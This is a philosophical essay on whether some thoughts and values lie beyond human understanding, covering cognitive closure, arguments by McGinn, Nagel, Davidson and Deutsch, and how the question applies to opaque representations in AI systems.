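# Thoughts and values beyond human understanding: whether they exist, how to look for them and how to judge them

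## What it means for a thought to be beyond human reach

A thought is beyond human reach when people cannot arrive at it, follow the reasoning behind it, put it into their own concepts, or even tell that another mind has it. The subject belongs to the philosophy of mind and epistemology, the theory of knowledge. Immanuel Kant argued in 1781 that people understand the world through a fixed set of categories supplied by the mind, and he took those categories to hold for any thinking being. Vlerick (2014), in *Biological constraints do not entail cognitive closure*, points out that Darwin changed the question. If natural selection shaped the human mind, its limits are products of its particular evolutionary history, and a mind with another history might have different limits.

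For a long time, the nonhuman minds in question were those of animals and imagined extraterrestrials. Artificial intelligence has added a kind that people can build and examine. Jedlička (2026), in *Quo Vadis?*, a survey of AI in the sciences, claims that a human scientist's part in some research can already shrink to setting the objective, prompting the system and supervising it. Such a scientist receives conclusions she did not reach herself. Most of them may be ordinary, and defining what it would mean for one to be beyond her reach takes some care.

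### Concepts, representations and values

A concept is a way of grouping things that a mind can use in further thought. Someone who has the concept of an acid can sort liquids into acids and non-acids, wonder whether vinegar is an acid, and draw conclusions from the answer. A person can have a concept without having a single word for it. Russian speakers must choose between *goluboy* (lighter blue) and *siniy* (darker blue), while English speakers can call both "blue". *Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to distinguish having a word from having a representation. English speakers can describe the difference by saying "light blue" or "dark blue", so a thought that only lacks a name is well within reach.

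A representation is a state inside a mind or machine that tracks some distinction and that the system uses in what it does next. The metal strip in an old thermostat is a representation because it bends as the room warms, and the bending switches off the heating. Rust on the thermostat's case may track the damp in the room equally well, but it represents nothing for the thermostat because nothing in the device depends on it. Pierucci and colleagues apply the same two tests to language models. They need the test of use because a network's internal states can be divided up in any number of arbitrary ways, most of which play no part in how the network works. People also keep representations outside their heads, in maps, diagrams and equations.

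A value is something that a mind treats as worth having or doing for its own sake, and that therefore guides its choices between outcomes. Values depend partly on concepts, since nobody can try to be fair without some idea of fairness. Philosophers dispute whether anything could make a value false in the way that a mismatch with the world makes a belief false.

### The space of possible minds

The usual framework for comparing minds comes from Aaron Sloman, a computer scientist and philosopher who published "The structure of the space of possible minds" in 1984. As Ball (2022) recounts in *The Book of Minds*, Sloman proposed to survey what different systems can do, including internal acts such as recognising a face or solving a problem, and then to explain what enables each system to do it. He saw no use in arguing over where to draw the line between things that have minds and things that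 don't. He expected the survey to turn up many sharp breaks and many extremes, with systems as simple as thermostats at one end, and wrote that "the space is not a continuum, nor is it a dichotomy".

*The Space of Possible Minds* (Shanahan, 2018) includes the minds of animals that evolved on Earth, extraterrestrial intelligences, minds that evolution could have produced but didn't, and every AI that people might build. *The Universe of Minds* (Yampolskiy, 2014) treats all minds as software and, on that assumption, proves that there are infinitely many. A reader who doubts that a mind is a program need not accept the proof.

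If minds vary along many dimensions, being more intelligent than people is separate from being organised differently from them. Pierucci and colleagues observe that the best-known accounts of superintelligence, from I. J. Good's "ultraintelligent machine" to Nick Bostrom's definition, still compare machines with people on reasoning, planning, learning and similar abilities. A machine could far exceed people in all of these and still think entirely in human concepts, as a tireless mathematician with a perfect memory would.

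A mind could also be organised differently and gain no advantage from it. Vlerick imagines two creatures that locate points in space, one by numerical coordinates on a pair of axes and the other by dividing a frame into smaller and smaller frames. The second creature may be unable to use coordinates, but it locates the same points just as precisely.

*The Non-Optimality of Scientific Knowledge* (2026) extends the idea to whole sciences. It suggests that an alien civilisation that started with different minds, mathematics and problems might develop a science that fits the evidence exactly as well as the human one but that no human scientist would recognise. The paper calls this alien science a "deeper" local minimum (a local minimum is a solution that no small change improves) but denies that it is a better science. These descriptions conflict, because in a search of this kind a deeper minimum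 is by definition a better solution. It is very easy to mistake difference for superiority in this way, and the mistake matters when the mind under discussion is a machine. High scores on reasoning tests do not show that a machine has concepts people lack, and a strange internal organisation is not evidence of deeper insight.

In *The Space of Possible Minds*, a talk named after Sloman's phrase, Ball objects to measuring all other minds against the human one. He thinks this encourages people to read human traits into AI systems and to think of their own cognition as machine-like.

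### Representing and understanding

People can represent something accurately without understanding it. Vlerick and Boudry (2017) draw this distinction in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*. People represent part of the world when they have a true theory of it, and they understand a theory, in the psychological sense, when they grasp it intuitively. They can also understand a theory that is false.

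Ptolemy's Earth-centred astronomy is an example of understanding without representation, because its students could grasp it fully but it was false. Quantum mechanics may be an example of the reverse. Physicists use Schrödinger's equation to describe the behaviour of subatomic particles accurately, yet the idea that one particle can be in two places at once may never make intuitive sense to anyone. Vlerick and Boudry compare this to a mathematician who handles infinity in equations but struggles to grasp what infinite space would be like. People might also have both, a true theory that makes sense to them, or neither, in which case they could not reach the true theory and would be baffled if they were shown it.

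Two terms that recur in the literature come from this. Representational closure means that people cannot, even in principle, state or represent a truth at all. Psychological closure means that they cannot, even in principle, grasp the true theory intuitively. The two can occur together, but people may also be psychologically closed to a truth that they can state correctly, as perhaps with quantum mechanics. Bafflement is weak evidence even of psychological closure, because it can wear off. Vlerick and Boudry quote the philosopher Robert McCauley's observation that a moving Earth, lethal microbes and solid objects that are mostly empty space were once as contrary to common sense as anything in quantum mechanics.

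A person can understand what a theorem states, and have excellent grounds for believing it, without being able to follow its proof or having any grasp of why it is true.

### One person's limits and everyone's

A thought is beyond human reach if no human being could grasp it. A reader who gives up on a textbook of general relativity has met only a personal limit, since some physicists find the book easy. Philosophers call a limit of the whole species cognitive closure. A kind of mind is cognitively closed to a truth if nothing it could do would let it grasp that truth. Colin McGinn, who argues that people are closed to the solution of some philosophical problems, defined the term in 1989, and Vlerick and Boudry spell out what it requires. The obstacle must lie in the mind, so events beyond the edge of the visible universe do not count, because no observer in the same place could see them,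 however clever. The obstacle must also hold in principle, which rules out questions that people simply never get round to. Finally, it must be complete, so that people could not produce any true theory of the matter.

"Nothing it could do" includes what the mind can do with help. Vlerick contrasts the unassisted mind with the mind as scientists use it. Scientists divide the labour and build on the work of earlier generations. Writing and mathematical notation let them store far more than they can remember and work through calculations they could not keep in their heads. Telescopes show them what the eye misses, and computers do work that would take too long by hand. With pencil and paper, a ten-year-old who is reasonably good at mathematics can solve problems that no one could solve without them. Vlerick writes that judging the reach of human knowledge by the bare brain is like judging what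 a crane can lift by the strength of its operator.

Help of this kind can let people draw a distinction without the experience that usually goes with it. In an example that Vlerick takes from the philosopher Rellihan, a colour-blind man picks out red objects by relying on his wife. A chemist picks out acids by watching litmus paper turn red. Rellihan holds that the man acquires the concept of red. Vlerick disagrees, but accepts that the man can now tell red things from the rest with his wife's help. Their disagreement matters wherever people must rely on an instrument or machine to draw a distinction, because they may be able to use the distinction without having the concept.

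### Four cases

In the mildest case, a thought is out of reach because people are unlikely to have it, though they would understand it if told. Suppose that dentists have struggled for years with a filling that cracks, that metallurgists know a cure for the same kind of cracking, and that nobody reads both sets of journals. Either profession would find the answer obvious once somebody stated it. *The Alien Space of Science* (Artiles, Weiss and colleagues, 2026) calls such ideas cognitively unavailable. It distinguishes an idea's coherence, which is how well its parts fit together as a possible piece of research, from its availability, which is how likely the researchers now active in a field are to propose it. Availability is always relative to some group of people. The dentists may miss a truth without noticing, but they run no special risk of error, because once they hear the idea they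 can test it like any other.

People can sometimes check a result that they cannot follow. In chess, for example, computers can work backwards from checkmate through every possible position with only a few pieces on the board, and some of the wins they find take hundreds of moves. A second program can confirm that the moves are right, but strong players who replay them often cannot explain what a given move is for. The same can happen when a machine writes a mathematical proof in a formal language such as Lean. A small program checks every step, but the proof may be too long for anyone to read as a whole.

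In such a case people can state the conclusion, and perhaps understand it, but they do not know the reasons for it. They believe it because it passed the check. If the check has a flaw, or if the statement that passed it differs from the one they had in mind, they accept a falsehood on trust. Jedlička lists opacity, hallucination (producing plausible falsehoods) and the continuing need for human oversight among the present shortcomings of AI in science. An overseer who cannot follow the work must also rely on the check.

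People can also locate a distinction in another mind without being able to put it into human concepts. Sperm whales vary the rhythm, tempo and ornamentation of their calls in patterns that researchers can record and analyse, though much of what the calls do for the whales is still unknown. Pierucci and colleagues compare this to what might happen inside a language model. Researchers could know where in the network a pattern of activity occurs, measure when it is active and predict what changes when they alter it, and still have no concept for whatever the pattern tracks. Pierucci and colleagues call such a pattern a xeno-representation. They distinguish designation, which fixes what researchers are talking about with a label, coordinates or an experimental procedure, from interpretation, which puts the content into human terms. A failure to interpret something so far does not show that nobody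 could, because the obstacle may be ignorance that further study would remove, as it may be with the whale calls.

Suppose a machine ranks outcomes as better or worse using a pattern that nobody can interpret. People who follow the ranking adopt a value without knowing what it is, and people who overrule it may be rejecting a value they do not understand. Safety monitoring raises a related problem, because monitors look for things that people can name, such as deception or harmful intent. Pierucci and colleagues worry that they could miss a risk that people have no name for.

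A thought that people could not even detect is the hardest kind to illustrate, since anyone who could point to one would have detected it. Philosophers therefore take their example from animals. A dog, in McGinn's comparison, is cognitively closed to the properties of electrons. It sees and hears what lamps and televisions do, but has no question to which electrons would be the answer. Some truth might be as far beyond people as electrons are beyond the dog. Such a truth would never even appear on a list of open questions. Nobody can prove that one exists by producing it, and Vlerick sees no way to show of any particular truth that a human mind could never conceive it. Equipment can make some undetectable things detectable, as telescopes did with galaxies too faint for the naked eye.

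All four cases can arise for values as well as for facts, but a value beyond human reach is different from one that people merely disagree with. A machine that cared only about having an even number of chairs in every room would have a value that is easy to state, though nobody shares it. Pierucci and colleagues treat goals that diverge from human ones separately from missing concepts. A cognitively unavailable value would be an ideal that people are unlikely to think of on their own but might well adopt if somebody described it to them. If people could not interpret a value, they could not judge it in the usual ways, such as imagining a life that followed it or comparing it with things they already care about. They would have to rely on indirect evidence, chiefly the record of whoever or whatever proposed it. Mistakes about values are also harder to correct than mistakes about chess or mathematics,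 because people judge their past choices by the values they hold now, so a community that had adopted a bad value might look back on the change with approval.

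## Deciding whether there are thoughts no human could have

Nobody can give an example of a thought that no human could have, so philosophers have had to argue indirectly that such thoughts exist, from the biological structure of the mind, the limits of other animals, or a single problem that nobody seems able to solve. Some opponents reply that these arguments are insufficient. Others hold that the idea of a truth beyond human thought makes no sense.

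### From a structured mind to a limited one

The linguist Noam Chomsky divides unanswered questions into problems, which people could in principle solve, and mysteries, which they could not solve because of the kind of mind they have. In *Science, Mind, and Limits of Understanding* (2014), he calls the existence of such limits a truism. The genes that let a human embryo grow arms and legs also prevent it from growing wings, and he expects genes to both enable and limit mental growth in the same way. Rats never learn a maze whose solution depends on prime numbers, however long they train, because they lack the concept of a prime. Which questions are mysteries depends on the kind of creature. Ants and bees, for example, navigate by instinct in ways that people can match only with instruments.

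Jerry Fodor, a philosopher of mind, gave a more general argument in *The Modularity of Mind* in 1983. Vlerick sets it out in steps, which come to this:

1. The human mind has a built-in structure.
2. A mind with a built-in structure is constrained in what it can believe.
3. A mind that is constrained in what it can believe is closed to some truths that matter.
4. So the human mind is closed to some truths that matter.

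Fodor supported the first step by saying that things without any such structure, like bricks, have no beliefs. Evolution is not a premise of the argument, so the argument would apply equally to an extraterrestrial or a machine.

The argument does not depend on modules, despite the title of Fodor's book. Modules are specialised systems, such as those that recognise faces or analyse shapes. Each handles one kind of input and uses little of the information held elsewhere in the mind. Pérez (2005), in *Mysteries and Scandals*, points out that Fodor placed science outside the modules, among general processes that can draw on anything a person believes. If he was right, the narrowness of modules does not make science narrow.

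Fodor infers from the constraints on the human mind that there are thoughts no human could have, but this inference is doubtful. A calculator that works only in binary is constrained, but it can represent any whole number that a decimal calculator can. A calculator with room for only eight digits is also constrained, and it cannot represent the number of people on Earth. We can't tell from Fodor's argument which calculator the human mind resembles.

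Vlerick makes the objection by distinguishing a representation from the thing it represents. He borrows a comparison from the philosopher Alvin Goldman, in which tailors can cut many different garments for the same body, but the body determines whether each one fits. If true thoughts fit the world in this way, a mind restricted to one style of thought might still have a fitting thought for each fact. Vlerick accepts that some truths may be beyond people, but he denies that biological constraints are enough to prove it.

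Chomsky argues that an infinite range can still leave things out. This is his answer to optimists such as the physicist David Deutsch, who holds that people can keep finding better explanations without limit. There are infinitely many whole numbers, but none of them is the square root of two, and he says that in the same way none of the infinitely many English sentences is Greek. The Greek example does not help him much, because translators can put most of what anyone says in Greek into English. English lacks the Greek sentences but can express what they mean, and Fodor overlooks this possibility.

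### Animals and the questions they cannot ask

The argument from other animals needs no theory of mental structure. Every other species appears unable to understand a great deal. Humans are an evolved species too, so it is at least plausible that there are things they cannot understand either. McGinn's 1989 paper *Can We Solve the Mind-Body Problem?* gives the examples of monkeys, which cannot conceive of electrons, and armadillos, which cannot do arithmetic. McGinn adds that a property is no less real because some kinds of mind cannot grasp it.

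An analogy like this can give people reason to take a hypothesis seriously, but it cannot show that the hypothesis is true. Demircioglu (2016), in *On an Argument from Analogy for the Possibility of Human Cognitive Closure*, compares the argument to an inference by the eighteenth-century philosopher Thomas Reid, who noted that other planets, like the Earth, are lit by the sun and have moons, and concluded that they might have life.

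Daniel Dennett thought the analogy with animals failed. In a 2019 essay for The Conversation, Maarten Boudry recalls hearing him argue in a public debate that a dog will never find out whether there is a largest prime number, but it will never understand the question either. People do understand questions about consciousness and free will. So the dog doesn't show that a creature can understand a question and be unable to reach the answer, which is the position some believers in cognitive closure think human beings are in.

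In 1996 Dennett gave another reason for optimism, based on the Library of Babel, which contains every possible book in a story by Jorge Luis Borges. One of those books must be the best short statement in English of the solution to the problem of free will. Dennett asked why people could not understand that book if they can in principle understand every English sentence. Uriah Kriegel went further in 2003. He held that understanding a question necessarily involves understanding its possible answers, so it would be a contradiction for people to be able to ask a question but not to think its answer.

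Dennett assumes that the solution can be written in English, which is one of the things in dispute. He also assumes that someone who understands each sentence can understand the book. Edward (2009), in *Nagel on Conceivability*, describes a child who knows the rules of chess and watches a player resign. Adults explain, and demonstrate on the board, that the opponent could have forced checkmate in four moves. The child has all the concepts in the explanation, including king, move and checkmate, but cannot follow why the win was certain, and tests show that in positions this complicated the child never will.

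Kriegel's claim fits a question like "Who broke the window?", because anyone who understands it knows that the answer will be a person. It fits requests for an explanation less well. People asked why children resemble their parents long before anyone could have described a molecule that carries hereditary information. Kriegel could correctly reply that those people were capable of learning the answer, but a theory of what questions mean does not show that people can learn the answer to every question they can ask. Many philosophers think that people understand the question of what it is like to be a bat but could never know the answer.

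Demircioglu defends the analogy by distinguishing two reasons why an animal might be closed to something. It may lack the language needed to ask about it, or it may have some limit unrelated to asking. He argues that Dennett's and Kriegel's objection does not apply to the second. Dennett himself accepted that a chimpanzee may readily grasp something that a dog cannot. If neither animal understands questions, that shared lack cannot explain why the dog does worse. The dog must have some other kind of limit, and having a language would not guarantee that people are free of such limits.

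Even if Dennett and Kriegel are right that people can answer every question they can ask, there might still be matters no human could ask about, just as a dog cannot ask about electrons. Kriegel allowed for this, writing that an evolved mind cannot be presumed immune to every form of "principled ignorance".

### McGinn's argument about consciousness

McGinn thinks he has found a truth that people can ask about and cannot reach. Brains produce conscious experience, and he is sure that some natural property of the brain, which he labels P, explains how. His argument that people are closed to P runs roughly as follows:

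1. Some natural property of the brain, P, explains how the brain produces conscious experience.
2. People could form a concept of P only by introspection, or by observing the brain and reasoning from what they observe.
3. Introspection reveals experiences, but not how they depend on the brain.
4. The senses reveal things arranged in space, and no spatial property of the brain would make it intelligible that the brain produces experience.
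5. Reasoning from observations of the brain introduces only what those observations need to explain them, and they never need P.
6. So people cannot form a concept of P.

McGinn thinks there is nothing miraculous about P, and that a mind able to grasp it would find the link between brain and experience as ordinary as the link between the liver and bile. He also uses the example of bats to argue that people could not understand a complete theory of that link. Such a theory would explain how a bat's brain produces the experience of echolocation. To understand it, people would need a concept of that experience, which they cannot form because they do not have the experience themselves. This argument counts against people understanding a theory of every kind of experience, but not a theory of human experience alone.

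The step about reasoning from observation relies on an account of how scientists form new concepts. McGinn says they arrived at the idea of a molecule by thinking of things like those they could see, only much smaller. Pérez answers that many concepts in physics, such as energy and spin, did not come from any such spatial analogy. McGinn also considers looser kinds of inference, and replies that they would still introduce only what the physical data require. But researchers can go beyond physical data by recording a person's brain activity while she reports what she is experiencing, and looking for a theory that accounts for both. McGinn could insist that combining two sets of data will not produce a concept that neither set supplies, but that would be a prediction about everything future theorists might think of.

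McGinn's own discussion suggests another way out. He asks whether any possible mind could solve the problem, and imagines one that thinks about brains and experiences in the abstract way people think about numbers. He says mathematical concepts do not seem tied to perception or introspection. If so, people already have a source of concepts that his second step leaves out. He would have to show that they cannot use it here, even though physicists often use abstract mathematics to describe things nobody can picture.

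Vlerick and Boudry argue that McGinn's whole argument rests on a confusion over the word "understanding". He wants to show representational closure, meaning that people can never state the true theory, but his evidence is that people find the matter baffling, which bears only on psychological closure. McGinn's 1989 paper gives this criticism some support. In it he asks readers to think of an observable property of the brain that might "allay the feeling of mystery", and he concludes from their expected failure that no observable property is the one needed.

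McGinn partly saw this difficulty. He considers whether people would still be baffled if God simply gave them P, and thinks they would not, because what they lack is the concept, and once they had it the link would make sense. He was therefore aware of the difference between lacking a theory and finding it unintelligible, but believed that in this case the two go together. His argument rules out one reason why bafflement might persist, namely that people know their experiences and their brains through separate faculties, but it does not rule out others. If the true theory of consciousness could be as hard to accept as quantum mechanics, people might reject it when they first saw it, and their dissatisfaction with every candidate so far would not show that the right one is out of reach.

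McGinn later suggested why human thinking cannot explain consciousness. In his account, people understand things by breaking them into simple elements and finding the laws by which the elements combine, as they do in geometry and grammar, and consciousness cannot be understood that way. Vlerick replies that statistical sciences such as epidemiology do not seem to work like this. Pérez adds that even if human reason works this way in physics, McGinn has not shown that this is the only way it can work. Vlerick and Boudry say they have shown only that McGinn's argument fails, and none of these critics claims to have proved that people can explain consciousness.

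### What tools and collaboration add

The case for optimism rests mainly on what people have already understood with the help of tools such as mathematics. Boudry, Vlerick and Edis (2020), in *The end of science?*, give the example of a tesseract, the four-dimensional counterpart of a cube. Nobody can picture one as they picture a cube, but mathematicians can work out how many corners, edges and faces it has. People can also combine such tools, and nobody can list in advance the ones that people will invent.

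They ask the reader to imagine extraterrestrial anthropologists visiting the Earth 40,000 years ago. The visitors find an ape whose brain evolved to deal with medium-sized objects moving at low speeds, and report that it will never understand curved space-time. The report would have been wrong, although human biology has changed very little since then. According to Vlerick, Kant made a similar mistake when he held that the human mind could conceive of space and time only as independent and absolute. Einstein, with the help of mathematics, conceived of them differently.

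Boudry and colleagues therefore place the burden of proof on anyone who declares a problem insoluble, who must show that no combination of tools would help, including tools not yet invented. This is a reasonable demand to make of McGinn, who is very confident about one particular problem. It is a much less fair test of whether closure exists anywhere, because nobody could ever pass it. Nobody could prove the opposite either, that every truth can be reached with some combination of tools. The history of science is also a biased sample, because it includes the strange truths that people eventually reached but no trace of any they could never come near.

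Collaboration raises a different difficulty. Probably no single physicist understands every detail of the discovery of the Higgs boson, but Boudry and colleagues hold that physicists understand it collectively. That seems natural if each specialist can explain her part to the next and somebody can see how the parts fit together. It seems less natural if no one could ever see how they fit. The community would then have a reliable result, and each member would understand a piece of it, but it is doubtful whether any human being would have grasped it. The definition of closure in the last section counts what people can do with help, but philosophers have not settled how much of the understanding may be divided among different people.

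Boudry and colleagues also think that any limit people reached would be more like a swamp than a wall. Each advance would require more resources than the one before, but progress would never have to stop. That would not be cognitive closure in the strict sense, which requires a point people cannot get past. It could still keep people from a truth forever, because they might run out of money or interest long before they got there, and they would find it hard to tell a very slow problem from an impossible one.

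### Nagel's nine-year-olds

Thomas Nagel's case in *The View from Nowhere* (1986) begins with differences between people and does not depend on any theory of how the mind works. A person blind from birth cannot understand colours as sighted people do. Someone whose mental age stays at nine will never understand Maxwell's equations, general relativity or Gödel's theorem.

Imagine a species whose members could never understand general relativity, however much they were taught. They have a language, which we could translate into part of our own, and they know a good deal about the world around them. Now suppose that they are the only intelligent creatures that have ever existed. Space-time would still be curved, even though nobody would be able to think that it was.

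Nagel then imagines beings who are to us as we are to the nine-year-olds. They could truly say that there are things about the world we cannot conceive. Finally, he supposes that these beings do not exist but the rest of the world is the same. What they would have said about us would still be true.

Nagel's example of a world of nine-year-olds makes clear what it would mean for some truths to be beyond human thought, and that such truths would not depend on any creature being able to think of them. It does not show that there are any. Readers who find it obvious that relativity would still have been true in that world have accepted most of what Nagel's argument requires.

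### Davidson on languages nobody could translate

Twelve years earlier, Donald Davidson had attacked an idea that looks very like Nagel's. His target was the notion of a conceptual scheme, a system of categories with which a person or a culture organises experience. Davidson (1974), in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, argues along these lines:

1. Two people have different conceptual schemes only if they speak languages that cannot be translated into each other.
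2. To treat what someone is doing as speech, an interpreter must credit the speaker with many detailed beliefs and intentions.
3. An interpreter cannot credit a speaker with beliefs and intentions that detailed without translating the speaker's words.
4. So nothing could be evidence both that an activity is speech and that it is wholly untranslatable.
5. So the idea of a wholly alien conceptual scheme makes no sense.

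Davidson argues that an intermediary could not show us that a language is untranslatable. Suppose we can translate Saturnian, and a Saturnian tells us that she is translating from Plutonian, which we cannot translate at all. Davidson replies that we would then have to wonder whether we had translated the Saturnian correctly. He concludes more broadly that speakers of another language could not state any truth that we could not state in ours. Nagel argued against this broader conclusion.

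Nagel replies that people have the general ideas of something existing and of something being true, and can use them to suppose that there are things about which they could never form a more specific idea. He returns to the nine-year-olds and imagines that one of them, a philosopher, suspects that there are truths his kind could never understand. Another tells him that this suspicion is meaningless. We can see that the philosopher is right, and that he understood what he was suggesting, though he could not have given an example. There seems to be no reason to judge human adults differently when they have the same suspicion.

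Edward complains that Nagel explains why his view is intuitive but never examines the reasons that led others to give it up. The complaint is fair, but Davidson's main argument is about languages that have nothing in common, and Nagel's view doesn't require such a language. We can translate everything the nine-year-olds say into our language, but much of what we say can't be translated into theirs. Davidson remarks in passing that he will "neglect possible asymmetries" of this sort. The part the two languages share gives each group ample evidence that the other is speaking a language.

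Even if Davidson's broader conclusion is right, there could still be truths that people can't understand. Edward's chess-playing child could say in familiar words that the opponent had a forced win in four moves, but could never understand why. Similarly, people might have the words to state every truth but be unable to follow some of the sentences.

Davidson's argument is also about speech. Researchers don't need to translate anything to show by experiment that a mind or machine represents some distinction. If every attempt to interpret a distinction inside a whale or a language model fails, Davidson's argument gives no reason to deny that the distinction is there.

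### Facts that no human language could state

Thomas Hofweber, a metaphysician, reaches a conclusion like Davidson's from the way people talk about facts. The sentence "There is a fact that Maria knows and Tom doesn't" can be read in two ways. On one reading, the speaker is talking about facts that exist independently of any language, in which case it would be surprising if human languages could express them all. On the reading Hofweber prefers, the sentence only generalises over more specific things the speaker could have said: that Maria knows the shop is shut and Tom doesn't, or that Maria knows the bus is late and Tom doesn't, and so on for everything the language can express.

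On Hofweber's reading, "There is a fact that no human language can state" is true only if one of its instances is true. But each instance would have to state, in a human language, a fact that no human language can state. Every instance is therefore false, so no fact is ineffable.

This argument depends on a disputed theory of what people mean when they speak of facts in general. It also concerns only what people could express in principle, so it doesn't rule out statements too long or intricate for anyone to take in. Nagel's nine-year-olds raise another problem. If they talked about facts in the way Hofweber describes, they could truly say in their own language that no fact was beyond them, although we could name several that were. Hofweber might answer that their word "fact" covers less than ours. But we could then wonder whether our word covers less than somebody else's, which seems to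 be the worry we started with.

A language can fall short in its structure as well as its vocabulary. Human languages typically pick out things and then describe them, as in "The tree is tall." In *Alien Structure* (2024), Matti Eklund asks whether there could be languages with a quite different structure, and whether one of them might be better suited to describing reality. The English sentence "It is raining" is slightly like this, because "it" does not refer to any object. Speakers of a language made up entirely of such sentences might say "It is treeing there" without referring to a tree.

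Two languages can differ in structure and still express the same things. In 1960 W. V. Quine showed how to rewrite the formulas of standard logic without variables, the symbols that normally stand in for objects, while preserving everything the formulas express. To show that an alien language could express more than ours, someone would have to show that translation into ours failed, and Davidson would ask how anyone could know that. But even a translatable alien language might be worth having, because it might make obvious some feature of the world that ours can express only clumsily. *In defence of a Dogma* (2004) also argues against Davidson that there could be alternative conceptual schemes even if every language were translatable.

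### Which of the four cases the arguments support

None of this casts doubt on ideas that people are unlikely to think of but would understand if told. Nobody was likely to think of curved space-time 40,000 years ago, but physics students now learn about it. The strongest evidence from Boudry and colleagues is of this kind, showing that people only needed the right tools and a great deal of time to have many thoughts that might have looked impossible for them.

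Both sides have helped to show that people can have a result without being able to understand it. Vlerick and Boudry's case against McGinn depends on this possibility, since they argue that scientists might hold a true theory that never makes sense to them. Edward's child doesn't understand the win, though the adults can demonstrate it on the board. Tools will probably make such cases more common, because a computer can do a piece of reasoning for people without explaining it to them.

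McGinn's P is the most fully worked-out candidate for something people can refer to but never form a concept of. They can refer to it as whatever property of the brain explains consciousness, but he believes they will never be able to conceive of it. He has not established this, and Davidson has not shown that such a thing is impossible. The useful evidence would come from what happens in particular cases when researchers find a distinction that some other mind uses and try every means they have of understanding it.

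Nagel has shown that the idea of truths people could not even detect makes sense, but nobody has shown that there are any. Dennett's and Kriegel's objection does not apply to such truths, because it is about questions that people can ask. Hofweber's argument does apply, but it depends on a controversial account of talk about facts. Boudry, in The Conversation, admits that such unknowns may exist and that some may stay unknown forever, but he calls it arrogant to presume so from the outset. It would be arrogant to claim to know what these truths are, but it seems sensible to think that some probably exist, since every other species misses most of what there is to know without noticing. Tools and language have let people discover much more than any other animal, but nobody has given a good reason to think that they let people discover everything.

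## What computation and counting say about the limits

David Deutsch uses the theory of computation to argue that people can think any thought another mind could have. A universal computer can do the work of any other computer if it has a description of that computer to follow. It needs only a few basic operations, such as reading a symbol, replacing it and moving to the next one. A person can do these with a pencil, so with enough paper and time she can carry out any computation. In *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, Deutsch (2019) adds that all thinking is a form of computation. He concludes that human brains can think anything that an artificial general intelligence (a machine that creates explanations as people do) could think. The machine might be faster or have more memory, but people could use the same technology to catch up.

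### Universal explainers

The claim that thinking is computation rests on a principle from physics. Deutsch proposed in the 1980s that a universal computer could perfectly simulate any finite physical system, and Scientific American's *The Physical Origin of Universal Computing* quotes his original wording. Brains are physical systems, so if the principle is true, then for any brain, human or extraterrestrial, some program can do whatever that brain does.

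The astronomer Martin Rees thinks that extraterrestrials might have brains adapted to concepts that people can't grasp, just as apes can't grasp quantum mechanics. In Patel's podcast interview *David Deutsch*, Deutsch replies that any such hardware could only be another computer. He argues that if someone lacked the part of the brain that produces mathematical insight, a device that sent the same signals to the surrounding neurons could replace it.

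A computer that can run any program does not necessarily have every program, so Deutsch also needs an argument about software. Following the philosopher Karl Popper, he holds that every thinker creates knowledge by guessing at explanations and criticising the guesses. He believes that any being that can do this at all is a universal explainer, able in principle to explain anything that can be explained.

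But two beings could use the same method and still differ in the guesses they are able to make. Two locksmiths may both try keys until one turns, but each can open only the locks that fit a key on his own ring. Deutsch says that nobody could prove, just by examining a thinking machine's starting state, that some idea will never occur to it. That may well be true of people too, but an idea could be out of reach even if nobody can prove that it is. One contributor to the online discussion *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* points out that people also can't test their own universality by looking for an exception.

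### Carrying out steps and understanding them

Another contributor to the same discussion objects that computing something is different from understanding it. With an endless notebook and endless time, he could work out a value of the Ackermann function, which grows so fast that even small inputs give numbers too long to write down, but he still couldn't relate the result to anything else he knows. The philosopher John Searle made a similar point in 1980 by imagining a man in a room who answers messages in Chinese by following a rulebook. The man's replies are perfect, but he doesn't understand them.

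Suppose a language model with seven billion adjustable numbers has a concept that people lack. To produce one word, it does roughly two arithmetic operations for each of those numbers. A person doing one operation every ten seconds without a break would take about 4,400 years to produce the same word. She would have reproduced the model's computation exactly without learning anything about the concept.

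Deutsch's defenders can reply that people have always used pencil and paper to understand things they could not work out in their heads. Einstein supposedly said that he and his pencil were cleverer than he was. The contributors answer that when Einstein wrote something down, the important points went back into his brain and he could reason further with them, which does not happen in the 4,400 years of arithmetic. One contributor adds that as a small child he could have learned to manipulate the symbols of Boolean logic, but he would not have known what they were for or been able to work out the rules again if he forgot them.

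Deutsch's stronger reply is that people could add the new hardware to their brains and run the program as part of their own thinking. The same contributor accepts that if this happened slowly and seamlessly enough, his future self could understand anything, but he doubts that this future self could come back and explain it to his present self.

It is also unclear who would do the understanding. Deutsch told Patel that intricate changes to an ape's neurons could probably give it a fully human intellect. He thinks this would be highly immoral, because it would create a person inside deficient hardware. On that description, a new person would occupy the ape's brain, and the ape itself would not have learned quantum mechanics. People who rebuilt their brains to run an extraterrestrial's program might likewise create extraterrestrials. The definition of cognitive closure does not specify how much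 a mind can change and still be the same kind of mind.

Deutsch himself accepts that some people will never understand certain things. Patel asked him whether the fifth or more of American adults who score at the lowest level on a national literacy survey could learn quantum computing. Deutsch said they could, but might have to learn much of a culture first. He compared them to an acquaintance who would like to speak Mandarin but never will, because he will never want it enough to go through the training. If individuals can permanently miss things for reasons like these, a whole species could too.

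### Limits of time and memory

Deutsch also accepts that speed and memory set limits. One of his examples is the travelling salesman problem, finding the shortest route through a list of cities. He says many versions of it would take a person longer than the age of the universe to solve. In Walker's *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*, he grants that real computers only approximate universal ones, since they have finite memories and eventually break down, but he thinks this makes no difference as long as nobody runs into the limits.

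Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, argues that differences in quantity can be so vast that they amount to differences in kind. His example is the difference between reading one 400-page book and reading every possible 400-page book. His field, computational complexity theory, studies how the work needed to solve a problem grows with its size, *n*. If the work grows as *n*², a problem of size 1,000 takes a million steps, but if it grows as 2ⁿ, the number of steps is 302 digits long.

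Because of limits like this, a faster machine has less of an advantage over people than one might expect. Suppose a machine is a million times faster than the computers people use, and both work on a problem that takes 2ⁿ steps for size *n*. In the time people need to solve a problem of size 60, the machine can solve one of size 80, because twenty doublings make about a million. A better method can help far more than speed. Finding the prime factors of an *n*-digit number by trying every possible divisor takes about 2ⁿ steps, but mathematicians have found a method that seems to need only about 2 to the power of the cube root of *n*. If another mind gets far ahead of people on problems like these, it will probably be through ideas that people haven't had.

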